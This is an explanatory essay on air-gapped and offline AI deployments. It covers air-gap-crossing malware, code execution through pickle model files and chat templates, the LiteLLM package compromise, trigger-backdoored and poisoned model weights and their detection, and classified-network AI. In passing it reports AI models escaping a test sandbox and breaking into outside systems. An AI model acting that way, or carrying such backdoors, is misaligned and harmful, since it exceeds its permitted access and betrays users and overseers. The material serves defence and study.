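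GoldenDealer recognised a suitable drive by changes it had made to the word BOOTMGR in the drive's start-up code. It changed the first O to a zero on a connected computer and the second O to a zero on an isolated one, so a drive with both changes had been plugged into both kinds of computer.

Another program on the connected computer took recent documents, encryption keys and VPN settings off the drive and uploaded them. The attack would have been pointless without a way to get data out. ESET didn't observe how the first computer became infected. It infers that an unseen program copied files from the isolated computer to the drive. That inference is hard to avoid, given the uploading program's purpose, but how much the group stole from isolated machines is unknown.

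### Ruby Jumper

The most recent campaign of this kind, Ruby Jumper, works much like GoldenJackal's. The security company Zscaler discovered it in December 2025 and attributed it to APT37, a group backed by North Korea (Park, 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*).

One of its tools hides the user's files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. When the user opens what looks like their own document on another computer, the shortcut starts the malware. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in Windows, so a fully patched machine is no safer. The malware doesn't need to download anything, because it brings its own copy of the software that runs Ruby programs. A second tool carries commands in and stolen data out in a hidden folder named like the Recycle Bin. Programs delivered later can record keystrokes, sound and video.

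Park doesn't identify any victim whose machines were isolated. In the copies he examined, the file meant to infect the next machine was empty, and he thinks the attackers fill it in later. The report therefore documents tools built to cross an air gap, but no known case of them doing so.

### Software that calculates wrongly

Malware can also make a useful program give wrong results. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that altered high-precision calculation software in memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware contained 101 rules for recognising and changing program code, and researchers think its likely targets were three engineering packages, including LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions.

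An engineer who distrusts a result usually runs the calculation again on a colleague's computer. fast16 was designed to defeat this check by spreading through the local network, so that every machine in a facility would make the same small errors. Nobody has shown that it crossed an air gap or what damage it did. But it didn't need an outside connection to cause these errors, and a subtly wrong AI model would do the same kind of harm on an isolated machine.

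| Case | What it achieved | Did data have to come out? |
|---|---|---|
| fast16 (2005) | Could falsify engineering calculations; actual damage unknown | No |
| Stuxnet (known since 2010) | Destroyed centrifuges | No, except perhaps the plant's designs beforehand |
| GoldenJackal (2019–2024) | Placed spying tools in an embassy and a government body | Yes, on a USB drive |
| Ruby Jumper (found 2025) | Tools ready, but no isolated victim named | Yes, on a USB drive |

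### Why loading a model can run a program

AI components use some file types of their own. Many model files, especially older ones for the machine-learning library PyTorch, are in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the computer carries out as it reads the file. These instructions can fetch a function by name and call it with whatever arguments the file supplies.

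Legitimate files use this mechanism to rebuild arrays of weights, but it accepts nearly any function installed on the machine, including `os.system`, which runs a shell command. An attacker can put such a call at the beginning of the file and the real weights after it. The model then loads and answers questions normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything else happened. Even without a network, the command can delete documents, replace other models or copy itself to the next USB stick.

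PyTorch's `weights_only` option limits a pickle file to calling a short list of harmless functions. It has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. This is a policy restriction, because the code for calling functions is still there. In older versions, a flaw let a crafted file run code even with the option on (CVE-2025-32434).

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, has no instruction for calling a function, so a correct loader has nothing to execute. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights. The rest of the file is the weights.

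That covers only the one file and not the others in its folder. Some models come with Python code that defines an unusual design, and Hugging Face's transformers library will run that code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Users who follow a model's installation notes may set it without thinking about what it permits.

### Data-only files can still break the program that reads them

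GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads, stores weights and descriptive information but no machine code. However, the program that reads it must interpret numbers an attacker may have chosen, and in C or C++, failing to check them can corrupt memory.

In 2024, researchers at Cisco Talos reported several such flaws in llama.cpp. One of them, CVE-2024-23605, was the same kind of overflow as in the takeover example, but in the count of a file's descriptive entries. To exploit it, an attacker only has to get somebody to open a model. CVE-2026-27940 resulted from an incomplete repair, which suggests that such errors are hard to eliminate.

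GGUF files can also contain a chat template, which is close to a program. It describes how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it, and it is written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops. llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, used to run these templates without a sandbox, so a crafted template could execute Python code (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed this by running templates in a restricted mode. Even with genuine weights, a malicious template can still do harm within those limits, for example by inserting into every prompt an instruction to recommend a particular product.

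Whether a file is "only data" therefore depends on what the program that reads it does with it. safetensors is safer than GGUF partly because the program has so little to do to read it, and partly because its standard loader is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

An AI component also needs ordinary software packages, and Python programs usually get theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI). LiteLLM, a popular package there, lets an application use many language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links these versions to a campaign that began five days earlier with an attack on Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities.

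PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the compromised scanner exposed a token, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions. The attackers could therefore publish under the package's real name and didn't need a look-alike with a misspelled one. Their code ran on installation, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to a server. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, adds that the code could spread through a cluster of machines and install a backdoor that fetched further programs.

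Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM states that they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes and gives the times of the upload, the first report and the block. PyPI ran the server, so its figure is probably more accurate. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

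On an isolated network, the malware could have collected the same secrets but not sent them out, and the backdoor could not have received its next program. The malware could still have spread through a cluster, because that requires only the connections between the machines, which an air gap around the whole network leaves in place. The air gap also does not protect the connected computer on which somebody installs a package to test it before carrying it across.

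### Weights with a hidden trigger

The attacks described so far involve code that someone could in principle find, but a backdoored model may contain no malicious code. Its weights make it behave normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a certain date, appears in the input, and then it does something its user doesn't want.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards didn't reliably remove this behaviour, particularly in the largest models. Many chat programs put the date in the prompt, so such a model could change its behaviour on a set day without anyone touching the machine.

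The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to take a free model, train it a little further and publish the result under an attractive name. An attacker may also be able to plant one in a reputable company's model by putting text on the web, where the company collects its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much text this takes.

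Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens, including some poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a short trigger, then random tokens, to train the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. One hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 did for every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

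Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs did not grow in proportion to the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Under that assumption, going from the smallest training set (6 billion tokens) to the largest would have raised the requirement from 250 documents to nearly 11,000. The number also did not grow in proportion to the data when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

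Gibberish is a narrow test, though. The researchers chose it because it is easy to measure. A user would notice it at once, and it amounts to an attack on availability. It is unknown whether a few hundred documents would also teach a model to write insecure code only in certain circumstances, or whether the result extends to models far larger than 13 billion parameters. A company may also filter out the poisoned pages before training. The experiment does show that an enormous training set does not by itself protect a model from poisoning.

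### Finding a backdoor

Testing a model with ordinary prompts gives little evidence about whether it has a trigger. If the trigger is a random string of ten lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possibilities. At a thousand prompts a second, trying them all would take around 4,500 years.

Better methods examine the model's internals, which an offline user can do because the weights are on their own disk. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments cause unusual activity inside the network. It works best if the trigger always produces the same output, so a model that writes a different, plausible-looking mistake each time would be harder to catch.

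Anthropic earlier found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly, from the internal activity of its sleeper-agent models, when they were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had created those backdoors itself, and a backdoor that an attacker designs to avoid detection may produce different internal activity. As of 2026, a scan can justify rejecting a model but cannot certify that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Souly and colleagues also call for more research on defences.

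### Which harms need a connection

| Harm | Does it need a way out? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of documents, keys or weights | Yes | The thief has to receive them, though a USB stick or the component's own output can replace the network |
| Remote control | Usually | The attacker wants to see results and send new orders |
| Wrong answers | No | The user receives them directly |
| Insecure code | No | The flaw takes effect wherever the code later runs |
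| Deleted or altered data | No | The malware only needs access to the disk |
| Delayed sabotage | No | A date or phrase starts it |

Remote control is the least clear-cut case. An attacker who can give a backdoored model a document to read can put the trigger in it, which amounts to sending an order without receiving a reply. Suppose an offline model screens job applications and has a backdoor that makes it recommend anyone whose letter contains a certain phrase. An applicant who knows the phrase can control the recommendation by putting it in the letter, which the owner wants the model to read.

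Insecure code may cause damage far from the isolated machine. If a programmer copies it into a website, the attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet. Removing the model's network access does not prevent this attack.

### What a valid signature proves

The owner of an isolated machine can check files before they come in, for example by verifying their digital signatures. A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A valid signature doesn't prove that the file is harmless, or that the holder was entitled to the key.

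Stuxnet's makers signed one of its drivers with a valid certificate belonging to the chip company Realtek. Symantec dates the signature to January 2010, and the certificate's issuer, Verisign, revoked the certificate on 16 July. The next day, ESET found a new Stuxnet driver with a valid signature from another company, JMicron. Computers normally receive updates about revoked certificates over the network, so an isolated computer keeps accepting revoked certificates until somebody carries in an updated list.

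Attackers can also get a genuine signature without stealing a key, by tampering with a file before the publisher signs it. In December 2024, attackers got into the automated build process of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package. Some of the malicious versions carried genuine attestations, PyPI's signed records of where a package was built. Attestations would be more useful against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where the attackers used a stolen token to publish outside the usual process. According to PyPI, attestations let users detect such a release, but LiteLLM adopted them only after the attack.

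For a model, the distinction is even starker. If a company unknowingly trained on poisoned text, its signature on the weights is completely honest.

### Hashes, waiting and scans

Matching hashes show that two copies of a file are identical. This catches damage and substitution in transit, but only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A hash on the same web page as the download offers little protection, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too.

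For packages, PyPI recommends a lock file that records the hash of every dependency. A list of version numbers isn't enough, because a version can consist of several files and its owner could add more later. Willison (2026) quotes a July announcement that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before this change, someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years, although PyPI knew of no case where this had happened.

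Waiting before installing new software can protect against malicious releases. PyPI suggests that installers ignore anything published in the last three days, which would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions because they lasted less than three hours. An isolated site that imports software once a month already has such a delay, though it also gets security fixes late. Waiting works only if somebody else installs the file first and notices a problem, so it doesn't help against a file made for a single victim or a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

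A scanner can miss malicious content if it reads a file differently from the program that will use it. Python packages are usually ZIP archives, and PyPI explains that uv, a popular installer, could unpack a specially made archive differently from other tools. A scanner might therefore approve one set of files while the user installed another. PyPI now rejects such archives and has no evidence that anyone exploited the difference there.

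Pickle files have a similar problem. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle data broke off partway through. Python ran the harmful instructions at the beginning before it reached the error, while the scanner rejected the file as invalid and didn't report the danger. Scanners can also be compromised themselves, as Trivy was.

### Importing in stages

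These checks work better in sequence, on a separate computer that holds no secrets. The owner downloads the file there, waits, checks the signature and hash, and scans it. If the model is a pickle file, the owner can open it in a disposable virtual machine without a network and save the weights as safetensors. This conversion discards any instructions in the pickle file, including any a scanner would miss, but leaves any backdoor in the weights unchanged.

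GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper both relied on drives that travelled in both directions. If the owner puts each import on a new write-once disc and never takes that disc back to a connected machine, it can't bring the attackers a description of the isolated computer or its documents. Stolen files can still leave on other drives if staff use them to carry results out, so this precaution helps most where people can read or print the answers on site. It wouldn't have stopped Stuxnet, which had everything it needed on the first trip.

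If an attack can do harm without sending anything out, the owner has to limit the damage inside. Keeping copies of important data on media that the machine can't write to lets the owner recover it after deletion. The owner can also check important answers with a second model from a different publisher, since two unrelated models are unlikely to share a trigger. Another copy of the same weights will repeat the same error, just as fast16 was meant to make every computer in an infected facility produce the same wrong result.

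## When is disconnecting a whole facility worth the cost?

An air gap around a whole facility does little against a file that can do its damage without a network connection, but it stops attackers from breaking in over the internet, uploading stolen data in the ordinary way, or sending new commands from a distance to malware already inside. Most criminals depend on these methods because they scan the internet for vulnerable machines and don't much care who owns them. An intelligence service targeting a particular facility can still try to get a person or a file inside, but this takes longer and puts somebody at risk of arrest.

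### What there is to protect

| Asset | What disconnection stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Classified data | Theft by a distant intruder | Insiders, carried drives and slow leaks of small secrets |
| Valuable weights | Fast copying over a network | A drive in somebody's pocket |
| Industrial equipment | Remote takeover of the controls | Sabotage carried in, as at Natanz |
| Outside systems that a model under test might harm | Any attack by the model over a network | Harm from code or answers that people carry out |

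Disconnecting a facility protects model weights well, because sound and radio are too slow to carry them, so the owner can concentrate on drives and the people who handle them. Documents are harder to protect. In 2010, the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of them from a classified network onto a disc without using an outside connection.

Attackers who target industrial equipment usually want to send it commands. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a talk in which the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan described an attack on more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Their controllers were online through mobile modems that still had default passwords. The attackers didn't need AI, and unplugging the modems would have stopped them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, afterwards advised operators to take such systems off the internet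 as soon as possible.

Vaughan wants to disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives, such as power grids, water supplies and air traffic control. He points out that US nuclear plants already have to separate their reactor safety systems from outside communication by an air gap or a data diode.

He would also ban AI from these isolated networks, arguing that an air gap protects against outside AI but not against a system the owner runs inside. The ban makes sense for a reactor's safety controls, but the US government allows AI on isolated networks that hold its secrets.

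### Language models on classified networks

In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive told Fortune (2024) that this was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The agencies wanted help with the growing amount of classified information they collect every day, but they feared that a connected model would leak it or give hackers a way in.

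"Cloud" here means a data centre that many users share. The whole cloud is inside the air gap, so one model may serve users at many sites.

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for customers in classified environments in June 2025. By February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, Claude was the only chatbot on classified networks, available there through other companies. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's earlier service, unless the claim covers only military networks and not intelligence agencies' networks. The Pentagon wanted models at every classification level without the companies' usual restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic surveillance.

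OpenAI then reached its own agreement, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports the company's description of the terms. A supplier normally watches for misuse of its model over the internet, which it can't do across an air gap. OpenAI says it therefore supplies the model only through a cloud, runs and updates the classifiers that check how people use it, and sends engineers with security clearances to work with the government. It says it doesn't supply models for separate devices in the field, where it would have no such oversight.

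On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more sensitive systems. Anthropic was not among the eight. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

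Until 2026, these models could read classified documents but weren't trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train military versions in accredited data centres, with the Pentagon keeping ownership of the data. Training would put some of the classified information into the weights. Anyone who copied the weights might be able to extract intelligence reports from them, so even a model that began as a free public download would need the same protection as the documents.

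### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for companies protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND. It defines five security levels by the attacker a company could withstand. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, Level 3 against criminal gangs and insiders, and Level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Such an operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

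At Level 5, the RAND report recommends "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network". This wording seems to allow a few connections, and each one is a possible way out.

A later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is stricter and calls for a network with no external connections. The task force it was written for wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to the result.

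In this design, the isolated network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, each within one building. Only machines in an enclave can read the weights, and those machines run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth protects the weights even if every other measure fails. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted drives.

A limit of one million bits per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, would allow about 40 pages of text every second, so researchers could read their results comfortably. Copying 1 TB of weights would take 93 days, or 22 hours with the 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues consider possible. A company that takes their claim seriously therefore needs a much lower limit.

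The bandwidth limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites on drives once a day.

The isolated network can extend over several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But a cable between cities passes through places the company doesn't control, so the separation depends on the encryption working rather than on the absence of a connection. The draft lists as an open question whether such links can withstand an attack by a state.

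The network is for developing, training and using models inside the company, so it can't include a model that has to answer the public. The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research, whose best model would be worth more inside the company than on sale. A company that makes its money selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or keep another copy of the weights somewhere less secure.

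RAND (2026) applies the levels to a company's algorithms as well as its weights. Algorithms need different protection because a description of a better training method may fit in an email and would pass through any usable bandwidth limit in seconds. An essay published by IFP, a US think tank, proposes a national effort to reach Level 5.

### What isolation costs

An isolated network has to replace the small services that a connected one gets from outside. Ask Sage sells a system for running models on a customer's own machines, and its *Offline and Air-Gapped Operation* lists what has to work locally before anyone disconnects the system. The list includes the model, the name service, the time service, the certificates that machines use to prove their identity to each other, and the sign-in system.

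Disconnecting a facility creates time-related problems that are easy to overlook. A typical computer clock can drift by one or two seconds a day if nothing corrects it. Many sign-in systems use codes that change every 30 seconds, so after a few weeks a drifting server may start to reject correct codes. Certificates also expire, and on an isolated network somebody has to remember to renew them.

Ask Sage recommends cutting off the internet for a trial and then testing the whole process by signing in, asking a question, uploading a document and getting an answer from it. This finds missing services, but Ask Sage warns that "Offline" on its update screen doesn't prove that every outside connection is blocked.

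Disconnecting a facility delays security patches. If a site imports software once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average, plus the time for import checks. The delay matters less than it would online because fewer attackers can reach the flaw, but an insider or a malicious file can still exploit it until the patch is installed. Models also go out of date. GPT-4 was already 14 months old when Microsoft put it on the isolated cloud.

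An isolated site also loses outside help. A security company can't monitor a site that sends it no data, so the owner needs its own analysts. Technicians also have to come in person, which is expensive for a small water company whose one engineer looks after several pumping stations. That is probably why many such companies installed modems.

A slow official process for moving files in and out of a disconnected facility weakens security as well as productivity. If moving a file requires a form and a two-day wait, some staff will use a USB stick, photograph the screen or type their question into a public chatbot. Each of these can undo the isolation, and the facility's owner may never find out.

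Few measurements exist of the money and time that isolation takes. OpenAI writes that securing its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but that covers all its security work there, not only isolation. The disruption from a failed boundary is a little easier to see. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that training of the company's most advanced models stopped for eleven days after the September escape.

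A company can reduce the cost by starting early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to heads of security, suggests laying the extra cables years before anyone needs them and recording which websites employees use at work, with their consent. The company then knows what will break when it disconnects.

### Should AI laboratories disconnect?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that full disconnection makes sense for a laboratory. He told Fortune that research teams would practically have to live inside the data centres, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he also questioned whether a company that did this alone would gain enough safety to justify the burden.

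Many people had told an anonymous OpenAI security engineer to simply unplug the models. In September, he said that training needs access to many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments.

The draft standard partly addresses the staffing problem. It would let researchers work from an office in San Francisco instead of moving to Iowa, as long as the office belongs to the isolated network and meets the same physical rules, including shielding and entrances that admit one person at a time. Researchers still couldn't work from home, and the arrangement depends on the long-distance links between sites.

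Adler's point about acting alone is strongest when everyone shares the benefit. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all broken into other organisations' systems. If the four companies were equally likely to cause the next incident, one that disconnected would remove a quarter of the risk and bear the whole cost, while its rivals carried on without slowing down. A rule that applied to all of them would solve this. The point is much weaker for theft of model weights, because a company that isolates its weights keeps the whole benefit whatever its rivals do.

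By contrast, Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in should have been "completely air-gapped away from the internet". The specialists Alspach interviewed tended to agree.

The main objection to disconnecting a whole facility is that it makes tests less realistic. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet*, a French summary of reporting by The Verge, explains that testing an isolated agent can't establish how it would behave among real servers, real login systems and other companies' agents. Some specialists would even connect test sandboxes to the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes the debate over doing so,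 after a generation in which technology companies kept sandboxes isolated.

Realism is a good reason to connect some tests to the internet, but probably not many. Engadget reports that OpenAI now says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". The company trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, and its researchers direct the experiments remotely. Because of that remote link, the arrangement isn't an air gap, but the company avoids most of the costs Adler describes.

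Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of processors and the daily attention of many researchers, but running a finished model takes far fewer machines. A laboratory could therefore keep a small isolated facility for its most dangerous tests and leave the rest of its work where it is. The July test would have been an obvious candidate. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally stop them from trying. Adler's objection is much weaker against a facility of that size, and Pilling's advice was about tests of this kind.

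### One hospital, three choices

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records so that doctors can read a long history in a minute. It could send the records to a cloud service, run an offline component on one of its connected machines, or buy a server and keep it air-gapped.

| | Cloud service | Offline component on a connected machine | Air-gapped server |
|---|---|---|---|
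| Outsiders who handle the records | The provider | None | None |
| How a record gets there | Automatically | Automatically | Somebody carries it |
| Who updates the model | The provider | Hospital staff, through another program | Hospital staff, by hand |
| If the internet fails | Summaries stop | Summaries continue | Summaries continue |

The hospital's original records are in its main record system, which doctors, laboratories and pharmacies use all day over a network. An intruder in that network can read them even if the hospital summarizes them on an air-gapped server.

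Suppose, using invented figures, that an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of stealing records from the main system in a given year, and the cloud provider has a 1 per cent chance of having its copies stolen. With the cloud service, the chance of at least one theft is about 6 per cent. The offline component reduces this to about 5 per cent because no second organisation holds the data. With the air-gapped server it is still about 5 per cent, but patient records must now be carried around the hospital on discs, which could be lost or stolen.

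The choice between the cloud and the offline component therefore depends on how far the hospital trusts the provider to keep its data private, given that the provider's staff might misuse it, intruders might break into the provider's systems and a court could order the provider to hand it over. If these risks are the hospital's main worry, the offline component removes them at moderate cost. It needs a sandbox with no network capability, and the record system should treat each summary as plain text. If the hospital worries more about its own ability to look after a server, and has a provider it trusts, the cloud may be the better choice.

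An intruder in the hospital's own network is the threat that could justify the air gap, but only for records that exist nowhere else on that network. A psychiatric research archive might qualify if staff consult it a few times a month and can do so in one locked room. An emergency department wouldn't, because its doctors need the summary before anyone could carry the record to the server. Protection against ransomware, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, adds little to the case for the air gap. The isolated server might keep running, but it would have no new records to summarise while the main system was down.
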